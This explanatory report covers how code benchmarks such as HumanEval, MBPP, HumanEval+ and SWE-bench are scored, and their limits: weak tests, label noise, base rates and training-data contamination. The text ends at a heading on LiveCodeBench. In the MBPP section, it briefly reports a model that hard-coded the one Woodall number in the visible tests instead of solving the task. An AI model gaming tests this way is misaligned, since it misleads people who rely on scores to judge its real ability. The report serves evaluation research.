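# Benchmarks for AI code generation and vulnerability detection: what HumanEval, SWE-bench, Devign and ReVeal measure, and their limits

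## How a code benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, which produce text or computer code in reply to a written request. In a code-generation benchmark, the model writes a program, and a computer runs it to check whether it works. In a vulnerability-detection benchmark, the model classifies existing code as vulnerable or not, and the scoring software compares its answer with a label that the benchmark's makers assigned in advance. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, of which 235 tested code generation.

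Benchmark scores also matter to people outside the groups that compute them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects, was among the evaluations it used in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks from its own models. In a later audit of another benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company repeated that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) charts new models' progress on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, also used SWE-Bench Pro for a time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An inflated score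 overstates a model's skill, but a deflated score may be worse for safety decisions because a developer could miss the point at which a capability calls for precautions.

### From a prompt to pass or fail

Take an invented task. The prompt consists of the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return how many vowels text contains. Capitals count too."""
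```

Suppose the model completes it with one line:

```python
    return sum(ch in "aeiou" for ch in text)
```

The scoring software joins the two pieces and runs the result against unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the result. The model never receives them. Here there are three:

```python
assert count_vowels("tree") == 2
assert count_vowels("") == 0
assert count_vowels("APPLE") == 2
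```

The function passes the tests for "tree" and for the empty text. It fails on "APPLE" because it looks only for lower-case vowels and returns 0. One failed test is enough to fail the task. In the simplest case, the benchmark score is the share of tasks on which the model's code passes every test. A common variant, pass@k, allows the model several attempts. Nobody has read the code before it runs, and it could damage the machine, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a sandbox, an environment that isolates the program from the rest of the computer and the network.

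Functional correctness means judging code by whether it passes tests rather than by how closely it resembles a reference solution. The argument for it is that many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a text-similarity score that researchers had borrowed from machine translation, for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that a higher BLEU score did not reliably indicate working code. They also observed that programmers use tests to decide whether to accept new code.

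Benchmarks that use whole software projects need a longer prompt, but the scoring works in much the same way. In SWE-bench, the model gets a bug report and the project's code, and answers with a patch, a set of changes to that code. According to OpenAI, some tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, while others pass beforehand and should still pass afterward, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another. A model's patch doesn't need to resemble the reference patch, or gold patch, which is the human-written change that solved the original problem.

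### From a function to a verdict

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define it more exactly, requiring harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker reads what should stay secret, alters what should stay intact, or stops a service from working. The programme runs a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which each known vulnerability has its own identifier. For example, CVE-2017-7597 is a flaw in LibTIFF, a library for handling image files, that could let a doctored image crash the program that opens it.

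CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies types of mistake. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, writing passwords or keys directly into a product's source code. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product.

A second invented example, this time in the language C, has such a flaw:

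```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buffer[16];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buffer);
}
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes of memory and copies a name into them without checking its length. A name longer than 15 characters overwrites the memory next to those bytes, and an attacker who controls the name may be able to exploit that. This type of vulnerability is classified as CWE-787, out-of-bounds write.

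In function-level detection, the detector gets only the text of this one function. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, describe the usual set-up, in which a label of 1 means vulnerable and 0 means secure. The detector computes a probability that the function is vulnerable, and a value above 0.5 usually counts as an alarm. If `greet` is labelled 1 and the detector raises an alarm, that counts as a hit.

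A dataset maker can label a function as vulnerable by finding the commit that fixed it. A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, and a fixing commit is one that repairs a security flaw. For `greet`, it might add a line that refuses long names. The old version of the function then gets a label of 1, for vulnerable. Croft, Xie and Babar (2021) reviewed 61 studies in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* and set out the steps: find the vulnerability report, extract the fix, and work out which functions it repaired. Errors can enter at each step. For example, programmers sometimes bundle a security repair with unrelated changes, so a harmless function can end up with a label of 1. A label of 0 has even less evidence behind it, because there is usually no record certifying a function as safe. It means only that nobody has reported a flaw. Some dataset makers instead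 have experts label the code, which is slow, or generate artificial examples with known flaws, which tend to be simpler than real ones.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Each verdict has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a sound function that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it clears. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

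$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of flaws that the detector finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that is closer to the lower figure.

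Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. Guo and colleagues imagine 100 pieces of code, one of them vulnerable, and a detector that labels them all safe. The detector is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses the only vulnerable piece. They also cite a real case in which CodeBERT, an earlier model trained on code, reached an accuracy above 60% while missing 70% of the vulnerable code.

### The base rate

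Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of functions in the examined code that are vulnerable. Suppose a detector flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 5% of sound ones. If 45% of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, it flags 3,600 of the 4,500 vulnerable functions and 275 of the 5,500 sound ones, so its precision is 3,600 out of 3,875, or about 93%. If only 1% are vulnerable, it flags 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, and its precision drops to 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

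With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

| Base rate | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3,600 of 4,500 | 275 | 93% | 86% | 88% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% | 24% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 16 of 20 | 499 | 3% | 6% | 95% |

Accuracy goes up as the detector becomes less useful. The bottom row matches Guo and colleagues' estimate for code by experienced developers, one vulnerability in every 500 C functions. The top row is close to a widely used version of the Devign research dataset, in which 12,460 of 27,318 functions are labeled vulnerable.

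*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that finds 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When there is one attack per hundred harmless items, even this detector produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

The makers of a test set partly choose its base rate, the share of functions that are vulnerable. Guo and colleagues list two datasets with functions from the same video software, FFmpeg. In one, 4,981 of 9,769 functions are vulnerable (51%), and in the other, 213 of 5,763 are (under 4%). Precision and F1 from the two are not comparable, even for the same detector. A high base rate also inflates the F1 of a program that labels every function vulnerable. Its recall is always 100%, and its F1 is 62% at a base rate of 45% but 2% at a base rate of 1%.

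*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) notes that developers would want to run a detector over all the functions in a codebase, so the lower rows of the table are closer to practice than the top one. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) supports this with experiments in which four published detectors produced many false positives on test data closer to real conditions. Retraining them on similar data did not fix the problem.

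### Three questions to ask of any benchmark

The usefulness of either kind of score depends on whether the answer key is correct, whether the model could have been trained on the answers, and whether the task resembles the work that people take the score to represent.

In code generation, tests determine which solutions count as correct, and they can be wrong in two ways. A low-coverage test accepts incomplete or wrong code because it checks too little. Without the "APPLE" test, for example, the faulty `count_vowels` would have passed. An overly strict test rejects correct code because it requires details the task never stated. If a test called a helper function named `is_vowel`, which the prompt does not mention, nearly every correct solution would fail. OpenAI traces many such faults to the origin of the tasks. Programmers on a shared project write tests to check one particular change,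 often after long discussion, and have no reason to make them fair to someone who solves the problem differently. In vulnerability detection, the equivalent problem is label noise, meaning code wrongly marked "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", and finding out how common it is requires an audit of each dataset. Cao and colleagues found that about 46% of code benchmarks had gone through no quality check, and that 85% did not ensure reliable judgement, for instance by making sure that the tests exercise most of the code.

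To keep test answers out of the training data, machine-learning researchers usually split a dataset in two. They train a detector on one part, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. This separation is easy to break. Arp and colleagues examined 30 security papers and found at least partial "data snooping", the use of information in training that would not be available in practice, in 73% of them. For example, a random split can put vulnerabilities in the training set that were discovered after those in the test set. Croft and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell significantly when the training data contained only flaws already known at the time.

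Large language models make it even harder to separate training data from test data, because their developers train them on text from much of the public internet. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. Excluding the benchmark's own files from training may not be enough, because people copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes. A model can also learn answers from another model's output if its developer trains it on that output.

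Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. They trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Scores stayed near those of the clean models up to about ten copies and jumped at around 100. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned to solve that type of problem. The thresholds probably do not carry over to large models writing code, because these models were tiny by current standards and were tested on mathematics. Rewording the tasks and testing again is still a useful check. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, 79.8% of code benchmark makers had not considered or dealt with contamination.

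Even with a correct answer key and no leak, a benchmark may test the wrong task. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test result supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of validity. For code, the practical question is whether higher benchmark scores go with better performance in real work, and answering it requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

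Arp and colleagues give an example of how poorly a score can reflect the skill it is supposed to measure. They examined a dataset of 39,757 code snippets, about a quarter of them labelled vulnerable, that other researchers had used to develop a neural-network detector called VulDeePecker. Some features, such as particular buffer sizes, seemed to occur only in snippets with one of the two labels. VulDeePecker relied on such accidental patterns, and a simple linear classifier got better results on the same data.

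## HumanEval: 164 Python functions and the pass@k score

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in July 2021. Chen and colleagues built it to test Codex, a language model they had trained further on public code from GitHub. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant. (In 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a separate software engineering agent.) HumanEval became one of the most widely used tests of code models, and researchers still run it. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a study of training methods, uses all 164 problems as a final check on its models.

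### Why OpenAI wrote new problems

Codex's training data came from 54 million public repositories and contained 159 gigabytes of Python after filtering. A benchmark of existing puzzles would probably have overlapped with this data. For example, some problems in APPS, another 2021 benchmark, come from the competition site Codeforces, and Chen and colleagues knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems. OpenAI's engineers and researchers therefore wrote HumanEval's problems themselves.

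This gave only partial protection. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a handwritten problem is not necessarily new. One of the 164, for example, is simply to check whether a number is prime. The benchmark was also published on GitHub, so future training data would probably include it, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Later researchers found leaked problems and gaps in the tests.

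The paper also departed from common practice by dropping text-similarity scores such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words a candidate shares with a reference text. In code, a small edit can matter more than a large one. Changing one "less than" sign to "greater than" can break a sorting function while leaving nearly every run of words intact, whereas renaming all the variables breaks up many of those runs without changing what the program does. When Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones, even though each wrong program gave a different result from the reference solution on at least one input.

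CodeBLEU, an attempt to fix the similarity approach, also compares the grammatical structure of two programs and how data moves through them. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that CodeBLEU agrees with programmers' ratings better than BLEU does. But CodeBLEU still gives higher scores to programs that resemble one particular solution.

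### One problem in full

Each HumanEval item contains a prompt, a reference solution, a set of tests and the name of the function to call. The prompt gives the function's signature, meaning its name and inputs, and a docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, reproduce problem 136, whose signature is:

```python
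def largest_smallest_integers(lst):
```

The docstring asks for a pair of numbers, the largest negative integer in the list and the smallest positive one. If the list has no negative or no positive integers, the function should return `None` in that place. Three examples follow, which the model can read:

```python
largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
largest_smallest_integers([]) == (None, None)
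largest_smallest_integers([0]) == (None, None)
```

The problem has 12 hidden tests, against an average of 7.7 across the benchmark. These are three of them:

```python
assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 7, 0]) == (None, 1)
assert largest_smallest_integers([1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]) == (-2, 1)
```

One of Codex's answers separates the negative and positive numbers into two lists and replaces either list with `None` if it is empty. It then takes the maximum of the negative list and the minimum of the positive list. Python cannot take the maximum of `None`, so the program crashes on any list that contains only positive numbers. The first test is identical to an example in the prompt. The answer is close to correct, but it gets no credit because it fails the first two tests and passes only the third.

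Chen and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple interview questions for software jobs. On three problems that they print, a single attempt by the largest Codex model had a 90% chance of passing for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 17% for one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for one that unscrambles a text, given the code that scrambles it.

### Deriving pass@k

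A language model picks each piece of its output partly at random, so repeated attempts at one problem produce different programs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. Researchers had already used this measure in 2019, by generating *k* programs per problem and checking whether any worked. That method gives the right score on average, but it is noisy because each problem counts as solved or unsolved based on a single batch.

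Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs, *n* = 200 for each problem, and counted the *c* programs that passed. They then calculated how a random selection of *k* programs from this pool would have done:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. The top is the number of ways to choose *k* programs that all failed. Their ratio is the chance that a random selection of *k* programs contains no working program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one. If fewer than *k* programs failed, every selection contains a working program and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all 164 problems.

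An estimator is unbiased if it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt failed, so its average is also (1 − *p*)^*k*. The estimate therefore averages 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is the quantity pass@k is meant to measure.

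It is tempting to take a shortcut and put the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, straight into that last expression:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{n}\right)^k$$

For *k* above 1, this shortcut gives an answer that is too low on average. The observed rate varies around *p*, and because (1 − *x*)^*k* is curved, a rate below *p* raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equally large error above *p* lowers it. The shortcut also amounts to returning each program to the pool after drawing it, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

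Take *n* = 10 programs, of which *c* = 3 work. For *k* = 1 both formulas give 0.30. For *k* = 5, the chance of drawing five failures without putting any back is:

$$\frac{7}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}\times\frac{5}{8}\times\frac{4}{7}\times\frac{3}{6}\approx 0.083$$

The unbiased estimate of pass@5 is therefore 0.917. The shortcut raises 7/10 to the fifth power, which is 0.168, and subtracts that from 1 to get 0.832. Chen and colleagues found that some of this gap remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*. Under the shortcut, a developer could also get a better score by generating more programs, without changing the model.

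The example in OpenAI's scoring software, *human-eval*, uses 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 in all. The software does not report pass@k when there are fewer than *k* programs for a problem, because no unbiased estimate exists in that case.

The formula also assumes that the *n* programs are separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises implementations that use the number of unit tests as *n* and the number of passed tests as *c*. A single incorrect program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976.

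### What pass@100 measures

pass@1 tells a user how often the model's only answer will work. pass@100 tells the user how often a hundred answers will include a working one, which helps only if there is some way to find it. The difference is largest on hard problems. For the unscrambling problem, a 0.5% chance on one attempt becomes about 39% over a hundred.

Programmers who have tests can run all the candidates and keep one that passes, but those without tests need another way to choose. Chen and colleagues tried picking the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or a fragment of code). With Codex-S, a version trained further on standalone functions, this solved 44.5% of the problems. A single attempt solved 37.7%, and choosing with the hidden tests solved 77.5%, so most of the benefit of a hundred attempts depended on having the tests.

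The two scores can also come from the same model run at different temperatures. Temperature controls how varied the model's output is. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of the 100 samples has to succeed. Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering the score for a large *k*, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting a range of *k* values.

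*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of *k* between 2 and 32, because a very large *k* gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. This is probably less of a risk for programs that must pass several tests than for questions with a short answer. Jiang and colleagues raise a more practical objection for agents, which work through a task in many steps: each run is slow and expensive, and an engineer normally runs the agent once and needs the result to work.

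### The first results

Chen and colleagues compared Codex with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two freely available models whose training data included some GitHub code. The number after each name in the table is the model's size in parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
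| Codex 300M | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex 12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for two of these results: 11.4% for GPT-J with one attempt and 70.2% for Codex with 100 attempts. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose text model, solved none of the problems. The smaller Codex model in the table has a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters but did slightly better, so training on code seems to have mattered more than size.

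Codex-S improved on Codex after training on problems in a format similar to HumanEval's. Its developers took about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-preparation sites, and derived about 40,000 more from functions in open-source projects. They attributed the improvement partly to the closer match between the training problems and the test, so some of it may not carry over to other kinds of programming.

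*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* says that a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course could be expected to solve more of the problems than Codex, after reading far less code. In tests of longer instructions, made by chaining simple steps such as converting a text to lower case and then removing every third character, each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. A person who can manage two such steps can usually manage more. On APPS, Codex solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems with one attempt each. Codex dates from 2021, and current models are far stronger.

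### MBPP, a benchmark from the same summer

In August 2021, a team at Google released a similar benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), described in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems, each with a solution and three tests. The typical solution is five lines long. Google's largest model solved about 59% of the test problems at least once in 80 attempts, but only about 17% of its individual attempts were correct, a gap similar to the one between pass@1 and pass@100.

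Some of the crowdworkers' problems were unclear. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying what kind of squares to count. Austin and colleagues checked and edited a subset by hand, which left 426 problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the share that the largest model solved rose from 63% to 79%, which suggests that poorly written questions had caused many of its failures.

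MBPP also differs from HumanEval in placing all three tests in the prompt, which lets a model write code for the tests instead of the task. In one case, a model asked to recognise Woodall numbers, a mathematical sequence, wrote a function that returned "true" only for 383, the one Woodall number in the tests. This was rare, and the model solved only three fewer problems when the prompt showed one test instead of three. More often, the tests checked too little. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems and found that 4 of the 33 apparent successes, about 12%, failed them. Cassano and colleagues consider hidden tests much better and removed the tests from the prompts in their version of MBPP.

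### What HumanEval leaves out

Even as a test of writing short functions, HumanEval covers a narrow range. For *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five computer science postgraduates to rate the difficulty of every problem. By majority vote, 84.8% were easy and one problem (0.6%) was hard. The raters also assigned each problem to one of 38 programming concepts. Fourteen concepts, including trees, graphs and object-oriented programming (a common way of organising large programs), never came up in either HumanEval or a sample from MBPP. Raters could choose only one concept per problem, so some of the missing concepts may still play a minor part.

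Each HumanEval function stands alone, so the model never has to find its way around an existing project or avoid breaking another part of it. Some later benchmarks test some of what this leaves out. *CodeEval* (2026) lists CoderEval, with 230 functions that depend on other code, and ClassEval, in which models write whole classes, or bundles of related functions and data. SWE-bench goes further by using bug reports from complete projects. HumanEval's tasks are also short. Jiang and colleagues put the typical solution at under 20 lines, so a score gives little information about work that takes hours and requires a plan.

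HumanEval cannot measure how well a model improves its answer through conversation, because it uses a one-shot format in which the docstring states what the program should do. In ordinary work, a programmer may have to find that out by asking. Austin and colleagues tested this kind of exchange on MBPP problems by letting a person give the model short hints in plain English. The model's success rate rose from 30% without hints to 65% after four turns of conversation.

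Unit tests check only what a program returns, so a program that passes can still be hard to read or change. People usually have to judge maintainability themselves. Chen, Guo and colleagues describe reviews in which programmers compare pieces of code without knowing which model wrote them.

HumanEval does not measure security either. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues prompted Codex models to write code that sets up encryption. The generated code often used clearly unsafe settings, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and larger models were not consistently better. Code like this can run without errors and return a key of the expected type, so it could pass an ordinary functional test.

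The restriction to Python has been the easiest limit to remove, because moving a problem into another programming language requires translating only its signature, description and tests. The model writes the rest. Cassano and colleagues built small translation programs for 18 languages and applied them to both HumanEval and MBPP. Codex matched or exceeded its Python performance in several of these languages, and did particularly well in JavaScript. A few problems could not be translated because they rely on flexible data types that languages such as C++ and Rust do not have.

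## HumanEval retested: missing tests, leaked problems and near-perfect scores

OpenAI gave most HumanEval problems only a handful of tests and put the whole benchmark on GitHub. Researchers later found that wrong programs could pass the tests and that copies of the problems had spread into the training data for new models. The best models also now solve nearly all the problems, so the benchmark can no longer be used to rank them.

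### EvalPlus and HumanEval+

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, software that adds tests to an existing benchmark. They used it to produce HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems but an average of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6. (The original average drops to 7.3 without four problems that have more than 100 randomly generated tests each.)

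The process starts by giving ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and a few of its existing test inputs, and asking for difficult new ones. Three such prompts yield about 30 inputs per problem, known as seeds. A language model helps because some problems accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But writing hundreds of tests for every problem this way would be too slow and expensive.

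EvalPlus makes most of its inputs by type-aware mutation, changing an existing input in a way that suits its data type. It starts with an input picked at random from a pool. If the input is a whole number, EvalPlus adds or subtracts 1. If it is text, EvalPlus removes, repeats or replaces part of it. It treats the items of a list in much the same way, so `[3, 2, 4]` might become `[3, 2, 5]` or `[3, 2, 4, 4]`. Each valid new input joins the pool and can be mutated again. Some mutations produce inputs that a problem was not meant to cover, such as a negative length. For 83 of the problems, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions by hand, such as `n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them.

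EvalPlus also needs correct reference solutions, because it runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same input and fails the program if the results differ. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution to problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets and therefore rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests had revealed this mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions for HumanEval+.

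Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so EvalPlus can also select a smaller set. It picks the fewest tests that still run the same branches of the reference solution, catch the same deliberately planted bugs and reject the same wrong programs from other models. The smaller set has 16.1 tests per problem and gives similar scores, with GPT-4 at 78.0% against 76.2% on the full set. The wrong programs were the most useful guide for choosing tests. When Liu and colleagues selected tests only for running every branch, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its 88.4% on the original tests, which shows that tests can run nearly all of the code and still miss most of the errors.

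### A wrong answer that used to pass

Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats and in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution worked like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The third line sorts the list correctly. The last line then turns it into a set, which in Python does not keep its items in order, and back into a list. With small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, the items happen to come out sorted, so the program passed all of HumanEval's tests. On an input from HumanEval+ where both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, it returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

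Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The extra tests lowered scores by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100, relative to the original scores. Weak tests probably inflate scores more when *k* is high, because a single wrong program that passes is enough to mark a problem as solved. The table shows some of the results with one program per problem, generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

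| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% |

Some rankings also changed. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder and beat Phind on the original tests but came behind both on HumanEval+, where it solved only two fewer problems than WizardCoder and six fewer than Phind. When Liu and colleagues instead drew many random samples per problem, Phind came first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third on both sets of tests. The evidence that weak tests inflated scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misranked these three models.

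Liu and colleagues note that problem descriptions often don't say which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors, so a reasonable program may still fail. Adding more tests cannot fix these vague descriptions.

### Searching for HumanEval in training data

HumanEval is small and easy to copy. For *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched GitHub for each HumanEval prompt and got at least 43 hits per prompt, with a median of 99. Many were exact duplicates. They also gave a commercial model parts of HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, and it produced the exact reference solution.

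The simplest way to check training data for benchmark problems is to search for identical text. *The Stack* (2022), which describes a three-terabyte collection of openly licensed code for training models, reports exact copies of HumanEval prompts in all of its Python training sets. But an exact search misses copies with different variable names.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions instead, using two measures of similarity. They moved a window through the training files one character at a time and counted how many edits would turn the text in the window into the solution. For each solution, they kept the 500 closest matches and ran them through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' code. Dolos compares the grammatical structure of programs, so renaming variables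 does not hide a match. They counted a solution as seen if either measure gave a perfect score of 100. By this standard, The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions, and The Pile, another public collection, contained 12.2%.

StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 64.5% of the 31 problems whose solutions it had seen and 22.6% of the others. For CodeGen-NL, trained on The Pile, the equivalent figures were 60.0% and 8.3%. The gap may be partly because short, easy solutions are more likely to appear in any large collection of code. Riddell and colleagues tested this explanation on MBPP. CodeGen-NL did worse than usual on the problems whose solutions only StarCoderBase was likely to have seen, so those problems were not simply easier. The same check is of little use on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in The Pile were also in The Stack.

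The overlap figures could be too high, because Dolos gave a perfect score to some programs with the same structure but a different purpose, such as one that counted values of zero or below when the problem asked for positive numbers. They could also be too low, because the search covered only parts of each collection and looked for only one correct solution per problem.

### Reworded copies

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) looked for training examples that pose a HumanEval problem in different words. Their software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the training examples closest to each problem, and uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same problem. For example, one HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the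 CodeAlpaca training set includes a request for code that does the same, with a different function name and a loop.

| Training data | HumanEval problems found | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (60 GB of Python) | 18.9% | Riddell and colleagues |
| The Pile (GitHub files) | 12.2% | Riddell and colleagues |
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 18.9% | Yang and colleagues |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | 15.9% | Yang and colleagues |
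| CodeAlpaca | 12.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 8.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 7.9% | Yang and colleagues |

An OpenAI model wrote the examples in CodeAlpaca, so a developer who trains a model on them can include benchmark problems without copying any from GitHub. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data.

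Yang and colleagues trained CodeLlama 13B on reworded versions of the HumanEval problems to see how much this could raise its score. Its pass@1 rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% they give for GPT-4. Training on versions translated into C raised it to 48.2%. A standard filter that looks for runs of ten identical words caught none of the reworded problems. This was an extreme case because the model trained on reworded versions of the whole test. Ordinary training data contains a smaller share of the problems, mixed with much more text, so it would probably raise scores less.

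In a more realistic experiment, Matton and colleagues added Evol-Instruct, a popular set of model-written programming exercises, to the training data of a model from their company, Cohere. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on a set of new problems did not change. The exercises therefore seem to have helped mainly with problems like those in HumanEval.

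Matton and colleagues built Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP) to test models on new problems. Programmers with competition experience wrote its 161 problems, which were hard to find online. Every model did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval, and the ranking changed. Mistral Large fell from first place with 92% to fifth with 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first with 64%. The lower scores do not prove that the models had memorised HumanEval, because the writers kept only problems that one of Cohere's models could not solve. The changes in ranking are better evidence of memorisation, although scores on the two benchmarks still correlated strongly.

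### LiveCodeBench: scoring by date

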